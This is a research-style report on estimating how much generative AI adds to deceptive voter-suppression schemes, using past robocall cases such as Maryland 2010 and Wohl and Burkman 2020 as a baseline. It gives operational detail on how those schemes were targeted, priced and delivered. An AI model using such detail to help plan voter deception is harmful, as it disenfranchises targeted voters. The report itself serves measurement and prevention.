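# Measuring how much generative AI adds to voter suppression, against the record of past schemes

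## What counts as a deceptive election practice, and what marginal uplift means

Deceptive election practices are false messages about voting, spread to keep people from voting. A leaflet may give one party's supporters the wrong election day, or a recorded call may warn that police will arrest people with unpaid parking tickets at the polls. People in the United States have spread such messages by post, leaflet, telephone, text message and social media. They first used generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) for this purpose at a noticeable scale in January 2024, when a robocall (an automated telephone call) imitated President Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary.

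An election official or researcher who finds such a message and establishes that its sender used AI still has to work out what the AI added. The sender might have spread much the same lie with a hired voice or a photocopier, and the AI may have changed only how the message was made. Or the AI may have helped the lie reach more people or made it easier to believe. The sender might also never have tried without AI.

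### Where deception about voting begins and ends

Minnesota has one of the shortest legal definitions. Its statute *Deceptive Practices in Elections* (2023) prohibits knowingly deceiving another person about the time, place or manner of an election, or about who is eligible to vote in it, with the intent to prevent that person from voting. The U.S. Senate bill *Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2025* (2025) would apply much the same tests of knowledge, subject and intent within 60 days of a federal election.

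The bill also has a separate clause for AI, because a person who uses a model to generate messages may not read all of them, and so may not know that a particular one is false. The clause instead requires that the person intended to use the system to produce false information and to keep someone from voting. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) had urged lawmakers to relax the knowledge requirement in a similar way for people who build such systems. When counting cases, "knowingly" therefore has to cover people who set up a system to produce false information, as well as those who write it themselves.

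Measurement also needs to count lies about who is speaking, which the Minnesota text does not cover. In 2016 Russian operatives urged Black voters to follow fake voting procedures, which is clearly deceptive. They also told Black voters to boycott the election. That call contained no false date or place, but it was persuasive because it came from accounts the operatives had created to pose as Black social justice groups. This report's working definition of a deceptive election practice is therefore knowingly spreading false information about the time, place or manner of voting, voter eligibility, or who is speaking, to stop people from voting.

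A false identity is not enough unless it is used to keep people from voting. *Voter Deception* (2010), by the law professor Gilda Daniels, describes a voting guide handed out in Prince George's County, Maryland, on election day in 2006. The guide falsely suggested that prominent Black Democrats had endorsed the Republican candidates for governor and senator, but it gave the correct date and times for voting. It apparently aimed to change people's votes rather than prevent them from voting. The opening findings of the U.S. Senate bill count preventing people from voting for the candidate of their choice as a deceptive practice, but the bill's prohibition does not cover this. Leaving such cases out is a judgement call, and an assessor who includes them needs some measure of harm other than turnout.

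Voter suppression is a broader term that covers any effort to keep particular people from voting. Restrictive voting laws change the actual rules, so a message that reports them accurately deceives nobody. Roll purges and mass challenges target the registration list. AI plays a part in these too, as activists have used EagleAI, a program that matches voter rolls against other databases and speeds up the paperwork for challenging a registration. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) discusses EagleAI alongside the New Hampshire call. A challenge harms voters through an official's decision rather than by misleading them, so its effect can't be measured by counting the people who received a message and needs a separate estimate.

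The definition also excludes negative campaigning and ordinary persuasion, which can lower turnout without lying to people about voting. An attack advertisement may leave a candidate's supporters too disgusted to vote, and an honest argument that the race is already won may keep them at home.

The definition also doesn't depend on what the law prohibits. The Movement Advancement Project's *Protections Against Election Disinformation* counts twelve states with laws that explicitly cover false voting information, and 38 states plus the District of Columbia without one. Because the same leaflet can be a specific offence in one state but not in another, convictions are a poor measure of how often people try to deceive voters.

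### The comparison that marginal uplift requires

Marginal uplift is the expected harm when actors use generative AI minus the expected harm if the same actors used only the other means available to them. Both amounts are hard to estimate.

AI researchers do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several uses: any gain in human performance (RAND), help to people with harmful aims (the UK's AI safety institute), and improvement from one model version to the next (OpenAI). The guidelines avoid the word as a label because it presupposes that AI helps. Marginal uplift, as defined in this report, can be zero or negative. For instance, an imitation of a famous voice may attract reporters and investigators who would not have noticed an anonymous leaflet.

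"Baseline" is also ambiguous. The same guidelines note that people use it for both a measurement taken beforehand and a comparison group without AI, which are not equivalent. If we compare the robocalls of 2024 with those of 2016, telephone prices, platform rules and law enforcement may also have changed along with the AI. Marginal uplift should be measured against what the same sender could have done in the same week without AI.

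Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for this kind of comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote it to assess the risk that models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) add beyond closed models or older tools such as web search. It adapts easily to voter suppression, with phone banks and photocopiers as the older tools.

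The assessor first defines the threat: who the sender is, what resources they have, what they falsely claim and which channel they use. A foreign intelligence service has different alternatives to AI than a lone consultant with a dialling account, so AI will not add the same amount to both. The assessor then establishes the existing risk. According to the U.S. Senate bill, incidents in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, included three million robocalls telling people to stay home on election day. The third step is to identify existing defences. Minnesota Statutes require an official who hears of a deception to give accurate information to the person who reported it, and federal rules restrict automated political calls. Many such defences work regardless of who or what composed the message, just as an email filter can catch phishing written by a person or a machine.

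The assessor looks for evidence of added risk only at that point. The evidence must show that the sender used AI to do something they could not have done as cheaply or as well, or at all, without it, and that existing defences failed to counter it. A compliance test, which records whether a model produces harmful material on request, does not supply this evidence, because the material may be a false polling notice that the sender could have typed in two minutes. Kapoor and colleagues add two further steps, which are to ask how easily defenders could adapt and to write down the uncertainties and assumptions.

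When they applied the procedure to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They noted that these studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not demonstrate added risk on their own. In two worked cases, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. The procedure handles only known threats, an important limit for elections because the first step will miss any tactic that nobody has yet thought of.

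### Votes lost as a product of three numbers

The procedure establishes what to compare. What to count is a separate choice, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that it should follow from an explicit model of the risk. For deceptive messages, the natural thing to count is votes lost:

**votes lost = number of schemes × people reached per scheme × turnout effect per person reached**

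Reach is the number of people who receive a message, which may be far smaller than the number of messages sent. The turnout effect is how much receiving the message lowers the share of people who vote, in percentage points. The main evidence for its size comes from turnout experiments. As an invented example, if forty schemes each reached 5,000 people and lowered turnout among them by half a percentage point, the result would be 40 × 5,000 × 0.005 = 1,000 fewer votes.

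The effect has to be averaged over people reached rather than over schemes, because if the biggest schemes are also the crudest, multiplying average reach by average effect per scheme overstates the number of votes lost. Lost votes also may not change the result. If a thousand lost votes would have split evenly between two candidates, the margin stays the same.

Researchers on cyber risk already work this way. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The method in their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is to fix every factor at its value without AI, then estimate how AI changes each. Their structure is worth borrowing without their figures, which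 the researchers call illustrative and advise against using for decisions.

Because the factors multiply, their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose AI raises the number of schemes by half, doubles the reach of each and leaves the turnout effect unchanged. The number of votes lost then triples. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2 are 0.41 and 0.69, so about 37 per cent of the change comes from the number of schemes and 63 per cent from reach.

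Cost, targeting and attribution do not appear in the product themselves. Each works through one or more of its terms.

| What AI might change | Main term | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Number of schemes; reach | A sender can afford more schemes or more contacts, if money spent on content was what held them back |
| Targeting | Turnout effect | The message or the audience fits better, so more recipients stay home; a narrower audience also lowers reach |
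| Attribution | Number of schemes | Senders who expect to stay anonymous try more often; slow identification can also leave a scheme running longer, which raises reach |

### Why a large ratio can mean a small harm

Relative uplift is harm with AI divided by harm without it, and absolute uplift is the difference between them. Studies in other fields often report ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) surveys weapons-related trials whose results include a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices on biology tasks and a 2.53-fold uplift with the model Claude Opus 4. Converting either ratio into an amount of harm requires a baseline. Quadrupling the harm from a type of scheme that suppresses 10 votes a year adds 30 lost votes, while a 10% increase in one that suppresses 5,000 adds 500. A finding about votes should therefore give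 both the ratio and the difference.

Total uplift is the change in harm from people who would have run a scheme anyway, plus all of the harm from newcomers, who would otherwise have done nothing. Ratios also can't measure uplift for newcomers, because their harm without AI is zero. Someone who would have handed out leaflets but sends a robocall instead is not a newcomer, so only the difference in harm between the call and the leaflets counts. Murray and colleagues define a "volume uplift" that multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes. This is convenient, but it doesn't show whether existing attackers are making more attempts or new ones have joined them. The difference matters for prevention because watching known offenders doesn't stop first-time ones.

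A tenfold fall in the price of one input need not increase harm tenfold. Suppose a sender has a budget of $1,000 and spends $100 on recording a message and $900 on 20,000 calls. Half the calls reach someone, and the message lowers turnout among those 10,000 people by one percentage point, so 100 fewer people vote. If AI cuts the cost of the recording to $10, the $90 saved buys 2,000 more calls. These reach another 1,000 people and stop 10 more from voting, which increases the harm by 10 per cent.

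If content takes up a share *s* of a fixed budget and its price falls *k*-fold, the number of calls grows by a factor of (1 − *s*/*k*) ÷ (1 − *s*). When *k* is 10, the factor is 1.1 for a content share of 10 per cent, 9.1 for 90 per cent and 18 for 95 per cent, so the number of calls can grow by a larger factor than the price falls. The formula assumes that extra calls cost the same as earlier ones and reach new people at the same rate. It also leaves out newcomers who could not run such a scheme before, perhaps only because they could not make the recording.

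So the share of the budget spent on content matters a great deal, and it was not obviously large before AI. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated that a highly reliable language model could cut the cost of writing propaganda posts by up to 70 per cent. But he stressed that writing is only one part of an operation and may sometimes cost less than maintaining fake accounts or finding the right channels.

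### Cheaper old tactics, or new ones

Researchers disagree about which of the three terms AI changes. One view is that AI is an amplifier, which makes old tactics cheaper but otherwise changes them little. The advocacy group Protect Democracy took this position in *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* (2023), which expected AI to do most damage by scaling up "tried and tested interference playbooks". There would be more schemes and they would reach more people, but the effect on each recipient would stay about the same. That can still be serious, since a tiny effect adds up across millions of people.

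Experiments available in 2024 mostly fitted the amplifier view. Summerfield and colleagues reviewed them and concluded that the greatest potential of language models at that point was to produce persuasive text quickly and cheaply at roughly human level. None of the three studies that directly tested targeted messages found a significant advantage over untargeted ones. However, these experiments measured attitudes rather than turnout, and Summerfield and colleagues expected that newer models might produce different results.

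Simon and Altay (2025) are more sceptical still. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, they argue that observers overestimated AI's influence in the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. One reason they give, in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, is that mass persuasion is inherently hard. If so, even a large fall in the cost of messages may change few votes.

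The rival view is that AI changes what a scheme can do. A leaflet carries the same lie to everyone, and a reader who doubts it gets no reply. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) says language models make it possible to compose content in near real time and hold extended conversations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes groups of cooperating AI agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. A skilled human caller can also answer doubts, but few senders could hire enough callers to hold a million conversations. On this view, the turnout effect itself may rise, even at a scale where senders once had to use crude messages.

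*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that components of fully autonomous swarms, such as memory and consistent personas, are already emerging, but that wide deployment is unproven. It also notes that a person who uses AI to run many accounts is running an AI-assisted operation, but not necessarily a swarm. Assessors should keep this distinction. Such a case fits the amplifier view at least as well.

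If AI is only an amplifier, schemes that use it should repeat familiar false claims through familiar channels, and an AI-made message should keep no more of its recipients from voting than a competent human-made one. Evidence against this view would include a direct comparison in which AI-made messages reduced turnout more, or a scheme that no group with similar resources could have staffed without AI. The benefit of AI may also depend on the sender. A state agency that already employs hundreds of writers has little to gain from cheap text and perhaps more from automated conversation, while for a lone operative the lower cost may be the main benefit.

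## Building the baseline from past schemes

To judge what AI adds for a lone operative or a campaign office, an assessor needs to know what such people managed without it. The best evidence comes from a few schemes that ended in court, because courts can make dialling companies hand over call logs, invoices and emails. These cases are an unusual sample, though, because most people who run such schemes never face a judge, and those who do may be less careful than the rest.

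### Paper schemes and the 1982 consent decree

The oldest schemes have the poorest data. The Brennan Center describes flyers with false voting details or warnings of arrest and deportation, often in low-income, Black and immigrant communities, but doesn't give print runs, prices or senders' names. Such gaps are common for paper schemes because nobody records who picks up a leaflet, whereas a dialling company keeps a record of every call. Flyers from the 2000s therefore belong in the baseline as evidence that people used this method repeatedly, with most of the numbers marked "unknown".

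From 1982 to 2018, a consent decree (a settlement that a court enforces) limited how the Republican National Committee could target minority voters when challenging their registrations. The decree concerned challenges rather than false messages, so it isn't coded as a scheme. But if party-linked schemes became more common after 2018, the end of the decree would be a possible cause alongside the arrival of AI.

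### Four schemes that used the telephone

In November 2002 Republican operatives jammed phone lines that New Hampshire voters could call for a lift to the polls. Charles McGee, the state party's executive director, had thought of disrupting the Democrats' efforts after they protested outside his office that October. His main difficulty was finding someone to do it. The vendors he contacted were unhelpful, according to Boudin (2007) in *United States of America v. James Tobin*, an appeals court opinion on the case. Three or four days before the election McGee approached James Tobin, a regional official of the Republican National Committee, who gave him the name of a telemarketing broker, Allen Raymond. Raymond hired a firm in Idaho, whose hang-up calls blocked five Democratic Party lines and one firefighters' union line for about 85 minutes. These figures come from a scheme that was cut short,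 because McGee's superior had ordered it called off just as the polls were opening.

The Department of Justice's *Telemarketing Firm Official Pleads Guilty in New Hampshire Phone Jamming Case* (2006) puts the total at nearly 1,000 calls, while Fox News reported more than 800. That difference hardly matters, but the price figures are further apart. The Idaho firm agreed to do the work for $2,500, but New Hampshire Republicans paid Raymond's company $15,600 for telemarketing services that year, the Associated Press (2005) reported. The $2,500 is the better guide to what the calls cost to supply, while the $15,600 is closer to what a client had to pay, though it may have covered other work.

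McGee and Raymond pleaded guilty. McGee served seven months in prison and Raymond served three. A jury acquitted Tobin of conspiring against voters' rights but convicted him of telephone harassment. The appeals court threw out that conviction in 2007, the trial judge then acquitted him, and the appeals court upheld the acquittal, Courthouse News reported. Shaun Hansen, the Idaho firm's co-owner, withdrew his guilty plea, according to the Sun Journal. The Republicans settled a civil suit for $135,000 after the Democrats had sought $4.1 million.

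The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire described the aim of the 2002 calls as preventing voters who needed a ride from getting through by telephone. Because the calls carried no message, the scheme was voter suppression but not a deceptive election practice. It helps show what operatives could buy at the time, but it does not belong in a count of people who received a false message.

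The Maryland robocalls of 2010 fit the definition better. On the afternoon of election day, the campaign of Robert Ehrlich, the Republican candidate for governor, knew it was losing heavily among Black voters. Public Radio Tulsa (2011) reported that at about 3 p.m. his political director emailed to ask what the campaign's consultant, Julius Henson, needed to keep turnout in Baltimore low, and that the campaign manager, Paul Schurick, approved the calls two hours later. The calls began at about 6 p.m., two hours before the polls closed, according to The Washington Times (2011). The recording implied that the Democrats had already won and that listeners could relax at home. It named no sponsor and sounded as though it came from Democrats.

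Henson dictated the script, and an employee recorded it herself and uploaded it to a dialling service with two lists of Democratic voters' numbers. The service called more than 112,000 people, according to *State of Maryland v. Universal Elections, Incorporated* (Norton, 2013). Of these, 69,497 received the whole message and 16,976 received part of it. Henson's firms had compiled the lists earlier for Democratic candidates, according to *Appellate Opinion Affirming Henson Conviction* (Matricciani, 2013). The campaign therefore didn't have to find voters to call that afternoon, and Henson had already included a plan to suppress Black turnout in a strategy memo.

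Maryland sued eight days after the election and won judgments of $1 million against Henson and his company and $10,000 against the employee. In the criminal case, a jury convicted Henson only of conspiring to leave out the required line identifying who paid for campaign material. The judge gave him a year in jail and suspended all but two months. Another jury found Schurick guilty of conspiring to use fraud to influence votes, the Associated Press (2012) reported. The Heritage Foundation's *Julius Henson* lists Schurick's sentence as 30 days of home detention, four years of probation and 500 hours of community service.

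The case from Canada's May 2011 federal election is larger and much less clear. Some voters reported automated calls that sent them to the wrong polling station, and others reported harassing calls in a candidate's name. According to a television report relayed by Cornwall and Kessler (2012) in *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate*, the callers apparently chose their targets by first asking people whether they would support the Conservative candidate. People who said no received a later call that claimed to be from Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, and gave a false change of polling station. Elections Canada's investigation became public in February 2012, more than nine months after the vote.

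The affair led to one conviction. In 2014 a court in Guelph, Ontario, found Michael Sona, a former Conservative campaign worker, guilty over misdirection calls in that riding (electoral district) and sentenced him to nine months in jail. His conviction confirms that someone ran such a scheme in Guelph, but not that the calls people remembered elsewhere were part of it, or even that all of them took place.

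The scheme with the fullest records is that of Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two conservative operatives. The court ruling in FindLaw's *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Jacob Wohl* reconstructs it from emails and payments. On 24 August 2020 Wohl recruited a voice actress through an online advertisement. Two days later a dialling company sent her recording to 85,307 numbers. The recording falsely warned that police, debt collectors and health officials would use the records of people who voted by post. The two men had exchanged lists of cities, and Wohl had proposed targeting Black neighbourhoods. The calls went to zip codes in eight cities. Burkman's firm paid the dialling company $1,000. The actress received a $50 retainer and "a combined total of $250", so the known spending was $1,250 or $1,300, depending on whether that total includes the retainer.

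Investigators didn't have to work out who was responsible. The recording named both men, and the caller ID showed Burkman's personal number. Even so, the legal aftermath lasted more than five years:

- In October 2020 a federal judge ordered them to call every recipient again with a correction, and then found their evidence of compliance insufficient, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023).
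- In October 2022 both pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio.
- In June 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, fined them and Burkman's firm $5,134,500.
- In April 2024 they agreed to pay New York up to $1.25 million, Newsday (2024) reported. Our Time Press gave the terms as a $1 million judgment that would rise to the higher figure if they failed to pay at least $105,000 by the end of the year.
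- On 1 December 2025 a Michigan judge sentenced each to one year of probation after they pleaded no contest, as recorded in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025).

Another scheme from the same year is less well documented. On the day of the Texas presidential primary, robocalls falsely told people that voting would take place a day later. The Brennan Center mentions the calls in one sentence and doesn't say who sent them, what they cost or how many were made.

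### From cases to rows

Each row of a coding table should describe one scheme, however many defendants or court cases it produced. Wohl and Burkman faced proceedings in Michigan, Ohio and federal court, and before the FCC, over one operation with at least two days of calls. Someone counting prosecutions and penalties would record it as four or five events.

Sources count messages at different stages. In Maryland, the dialling service placed more than 112,000 calls, about 86,500 people heard at least part of the recording, and 69,497 heard all of it. Treating the number of calls placed as reach would overstate it by 30 per cent, or by about 60 per cent if only a complete message counts. It's best to record each stage in a separate column and not to fill gaps in one with figures from another.

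Some sources conflict because one of them is wrong. Cornwall and Kessler put the Maryland calls at around 15,000, citing a *Washington Post* story from three days after the election. The court's total is more than seven times as high. The *Post* published its story before the state filed its lawsuit, whereas the court had the dialling service's records. The court's figure should therefore replace the earlier one rather than be averaged with it. News reports of 110,000 calls are rounding the court's total. A sevenfold error in one cell could easily be larger than any AI effect the assessor hopes to measure, so it is worth tracing each number back to whoever first counted it.

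Other figures conflict only because each body counted something different. The FCC's *In the Matter of John M. Burkman Jacob Alexander Wohl* (2023) deals with 1,141 calls, because the FCC penalised only calls made to mobile phones without consent. Michigan's attorney general counted nearly 12,000 numbers with a Detroit address, and the federal court counted all 85,307 calls the dialling company sent on 26 August. All three figures can be correct, but a researcher who found only the FCC's order would understate the scheme by a factor of 75. Even the highest figure may be too low, because a press release from the FCC (2023) also dates calls to 14 September, and FCC investigators subpoenaed two dialling platforms. The table therefore has "at least 85,307".

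Legal outcomes also go out of date. The Department of Justice's 2006 announcement lists Hansen's guilty plea and Tobin's conviction, but neither lasted. Coders should record the latest outcome they can find, with its date. They should also record the time until someone identified a sender separately from the time until a verdict, which depends mostly on the courts. If the date of identification is unknown, a later event sets an upper limit on the time it took. Raymond, for example, pleaded guilty 19 months after the New Hampshire jamming, so investigators had identified him by then, and probably well before.

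| Scheme | Channel | Messages sent | Targets and how senders chose them | Known price | Time until someone identified a sender | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyers, 2000s | Paper | Unknown | Often low-income, Black or immigrant communities; method unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly unknown |
| New Hampshire, 2002 | Hang-up calls | 800 to 1,000 calls, with no message | Six lines used by Democrats and a firefighters' union | $2,500 to the calling firm; $15,600 to the broker | Unknown; at most 19 months | Prison for two men; one acquittal; $135,000 civil settlement |
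| Maryland, 2010 | Robocall | More than 112,000 placed; 69,497 heard in full | Democratic voters, from a consultant's old client lists | Unknown | At most 8 days | Two convictions; civil judgments of $1,010,000 |
| Canada, 2011 | Mainly robocalls | Unknown | Opposition supporters, apparently picked out by an earlier call | Unknown | Unknown; inquiry public after nine months | One conviction, in Guelph |
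| Texas primary, 2020 | Robocall | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wohl and Burkman, 2020 | Robocall | At least 85,307 placed | Zip codes in eight cities, with a focus on Black neighbourhoods | $1,000 for dialling; $250 or $300 for the voice | None needed, as they named themselves | Pleas in two states; probation in Michigan; FCC fine; New York settlement |

"Unknown" in the table never means zero. If a spreadsheet treats an empty price as $0, the average scheme will look much cheaper than it was. The table also leaves out social media schemes, such as Russia's Facebook advertisements and Douglass Mackey's false voting instructions in 2016, because counts of views and calls aren't comparable.

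### What people managed without AI

The table is most useful as proof that a few people without AI could deliver a false message to roughly 70,000 voters in an evening. In Maryland, about three hours passed between the political director's email and the first calls, and an employee read the script. AI could have produced that recording faster, but it would have saved little time. Wohl and Burkman took two days and hired a stranger whose voice they thought would suit their audience.

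Their scheme also gives the only usable price per call. If the $1,000 paid only for the 85,307 calls, each cost about 1.2 cents. The callers argued to the FCC that only about half of the calls could have been "completed", by their own definition, which would make the price about 2.3 cents per completed call. They were contesting a fine, so they had a reason to choose a low completion figure. If 77 per cent of the calls delivered at least part of the message, as in Maryland, each of those cost about 1.5 cents. None of these prices includes the operatives' time, and it isn't clear whether the payment also covered the September calls. Still, dialling cost about a thousand dollars and the voice a few hundred, which many people could afford.

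New Hampshire's price can't be compared with this. Dividing $2,500 by 1,000 calls gives $2.50 each, but the client was buying blocked telephone lines over a longer period than the 85 minutes it got. What the case does show is that money wasn't always the limit. McGee had a budget and still struggled to find a vendor who would help. For a baseline, the willingness of other people to take part is worth recording whenever a source mentions it, because a tool that replaces an accomplice could matter more than one that saves the accomplice's fee. (McGee would still have needed a telephone company to carry the calls.)

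The table has no entry for votes lost because no court established how many people stayed at home. Individual reactions differed. One man in Baltimore found the 2010 call so suspicious that he decided to vote and to report it. A New York man who heard the Wohl and Burkman recording voted in person that year but later asked to be removed from the voter roll because he feared that others would use his information to intimidate him. A civic group in the same case spent $10,000 to $20,000 worth of staff time and technology on countering the calls, at least seven times what the callers are known to have spent. That spending is also a harm, but a model that counts only votes will leave it out.

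The table has no examples of several things that people now worry about. None of the recordings is known to have copied a particular person's voice, and none could answer a question, so the Maryland and 2020 robocalls are the wrong comparison for an automated conversation. To estimate what a sender could do in these respects without AI, an assessor would have to find out what a human impersonator or a staffed phone bank costs.

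Six rows also cannot show how often people attempted such schemes or how large a typical one was. Only two rows have a count of false messages, and an average of two self-selected cases is not worth calculating.

### Which schemes are missing

Public Radio Tulsa reported in 2011 that people behind such schemes were rarely caught, let alone taken to court. The Brennan Center adds that some schemes go unpunished because intent is hard to prove or the wording is ambiguous. The U.S. Senate bill mentions three million robocalls in 2020, which would be about fifteen times as many as the Maryland and the Wohl and Burkman calls combined. A total alone doesn't give enough detail to fill a row, so the best-documented schemes shape the baseline, and bigger ones may hardly affect it.

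The senders in the table also made mistakes that helped investigators. Wohl and Burkman gave their names. Henson's company placed the Maryland calls through its own account, and the script referred to President Obama, who wasn't on any ballot in the state that year. One recipient testified that this had made her suspicious. A more careful consultant with the same lists and dialling service might have run an equally large scheme and never appeared in a court record. If the table makes people without AI look less competent than they were, estimates of AI's marginal uplift will be too high.

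Size biases the table in the other direction, toward large schemes, because a scheme that reaches 100,000 people has many more chances to annoy someone who complains than one that reaches 200. The typical scheme is therefore probably smaller than those in the table, while the typical sender is probably more careful. The table seems safer as a guide to what capable people could do than to what an average sender did.

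Publicity also biases the record, and the best evidence of this comes from Canada. When the investigation became news, 18 ridings were under scrutiny. According to Cornwall and Kessler, the list had grown to 27 by 26 February 2012, to more than 50 in early March, and to 77, a quarter of the country's 308 ridings, by the time they wrote in April. Nobody had placed a new call in the meantime, since the election had been over for nine months. Some people must have realised only when they heard the news that a call they had received was false. Others may have reinterpreted an honest mistake or an ordinary campaign call.

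Cornwall and Kessler chose the list of 27, partly because it had apparently leaked from inside Elections Canada. They regarded the later additions as less trustworthy. With the longer lists, their estimate of the calls' effect on turnout becomes much smaller and statistically insignificant. This would be expected if many of the added ridings had received no such calls, but also if the early result had been a fluke, so it doesn't settle which list is right.

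The early list was not a random sample either. Its ridings were won by an average of 16.3 percentage points, against 22.8 elsewhere. Whoever placed the calls may have preferred close races, where a few votes are more likely to change the result. But parties and reporters pay more attention to close races, and would be more likely to hear of a scheme there.

### Correcting for what nobody reported

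Complaints to hotlines and election offices can fill part of the gap if someone recorded when each one came in. The most useful complaints date from before the first news report. An assessor should fix the date of that report in advance, count earlier and later complaints separately, and check whether the conclusion holds with the earlier ones alone. Each complaint also needs the date of the message and, if possible, a recording, a photograph or the caller's number, so that the assessor can count a hundred complaints about one robocall as one scheme.

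The Canadian list can be treated the same way, by running the analysis with 18, 27 and 77 ridings to see how much the result depends on the count. These counts are scenarios rather than strict limits, because some of the original 18 may have been false alarms and callers may have reached ridings where nobody complained.

Two separate sets of records allow a better estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count animals they can't see. Suppose a voters' hotline recorded *A* schemes and election offices recorded *B*, and that *M* schemes appear in both sets. If a scheme's chance of reaching one set doesn't depend on whether it reached the other, then:

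**estimated number of schemes = *A* × *B* ÷ *M***

In an invented example, a hotline recorded 60 schemes, election offices recorded 40, and 20 appear in both records. The estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120. The two records contain 80 different schemes, so about 40 went unrecorded.

The independence assumption rarely holds. A news story prompts people to contact both the hotline and the election office, and large schemes are more likely than small ones to appear in both sets. Both effects make the overlap too big and the estimate too low, so 120 would be closer to a minimum. Hotline staff who pass complaints on to officials create the same problem, and the assessor should remove those referrals first. But if voters who have told one body don't tell the other, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Where there are enough cases, separate estimates for flyers and robocalls,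 and for large and small schemes, reduce these problems.

Surveys can reach people who never complained, but researchers have to allow for false memories. In a Canadian poll in March 2012, 4 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that they had received a call intended to confuse them about where to vote. That would be roughly a million people, but Elections Canada received just over 30,000 reports. Taken at face value, these figures imply that only about one recipient in 33 reported the call. Sampling error alone, which Cornwall and Kessler put at about two percentage points, means the number of recipients could be anywhere from half a million to one and a half million.

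False memories could matter more. Let *o* be the share of people who say they received a call, *r* the share of real recipients who remember it, and *f* the share of everyone else who wrongly believe they received one. Then:

**true share reached = (*o* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)**

Suppose that 80 per cent of real recipients remember the call. If 1 per cent of people who got no call wrongly report one, the poll implies that 3.8 per cent of Canadians received one, or about 950,000. If 3 per cent wrongly report one, the true share falls to 1.3 per cent, or about 325,000. If 4 per cent do, the poll result could occur even if nobody received a call. Weeks of front-page coverage could plausibly produce an error rate that high. A pollster could measure the error rate by asking the same question in a place where call logs show that no such calls went out, or by asking about a fictitious call.

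Known recipients are hard to reach afterwards. FCC staff called the 1,141 mobile numbers in the Wohl and Burkman case, but most people didn't answer and only two gave interviews. An assessor who needs recipients' own accounts should collect them within days, before people forget or news coverage affects what they remember.

Many elections will have neither a second set of records nor a survey. For these, researchers can only assume a range for the chance that anyone notices a scheme, and divide the number of recorded schemes by each end of that range. Ten recorded schemes imply a total of 20 if people notice half of them and 100 if they notice a tenth. This range is wide, but using the recorded ten as the total would give a baseline that is too low.

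The chance that a scheme is noticed also has to be estimated separately for the years before and after generative AI. Suppose people attempt 50 schemes in each of two elections. In the earlier election, the public notices 10 per cent of them. In the later one, 30 per cent are noticed because reporters are looking out for cloned voices and officials have opened a hotline. The recorded number rises from 5 to 15 although nothing about the schemes has changed, and anyone who simply compared the two totals would wrongly conclude that AI had tripled the number of schemes.

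## Estimating how many people a deceptive message keeps from voting

A complete count of schemes and recipients would not show how many people deceptive messages kept from voting, because that also depends on the messages' effect on turnout. Researchers can't measure this effect by sending a false polling date to a random half of a town and comparing turnout, since that would itself be a deceptive election practice. The best available evidence comes from a mock election, from attempts to infer the effect from real turnout records, and from a much larger set of experiments with lawful political messages.

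The studies also count different people. Some estimate the effect on everyone a sender tried to reach, others the effect on people who actually received something. Suppose a sender targets 1,000 people, 500 of them receive the message, and 10 of those stay home because of it. Turnout falls by 1 percentage point among the people targeted but by 2 points among recipients. The calculation of lost votes needs the figure for recipients, which an assessor can get by division:

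**effect per recipient = effect across the whole group ÷ share of the group reached**

This assumes that the message had no effect on people who never received it. If the estimate of how many people received it is wrong, the estimate of its effect on turnout will be wrong too.

### A false message in a mock election

Barton's *Keeping Out the Vote* came closest to a direct test. He first asked to run his experiment in a student government election, but university administrators would not let him "tamper" with it, and he feared that using private elections, such as those of homeowners' associations, could lead to legal action. So he set up a mock election at a Virginia university, on the same day in 2009 as the state's real election for governor. Students registered in advance and voted online for the real candidates. To give them a reason to vote in an election that had no real effect, he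 entered everyone who voted in a draw for $1,000.

Barton randomly divided the 380 registered students into four groups of 95. On election morning, one group received an email from an unfamiliar sender falsely saying the election was off. Another group received only a warning about voter suppression, about a week earlier. A third group received both emails, and the control group received neither.

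| Group | Voted, out of 95 | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Neither email | 11 | 11.6% |
| False email only | 6 | 6.3% |
| Warning only | 12 | 12.6% |
| Warning, then false email | 11 | 11.6% |

Turnout roughly halved among students who received only the false email, but the difference is five people. Barton's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.10, so if the email had no effect, chance would produce a drop at least this large about one time in ten. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 3.

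The warning appears to have cancelled the effect of the lie. But this result depends on the same five votes, so the evidence that warnings protect people is no stronger than the evidence that the lie worked. Students who weren't majoring in a political subject seemed more vulnerable, with turnout 8 to 10 points lower after the false email. The warning's effect was also less clear among these students, since those who received both emails had lower turnout than the control group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

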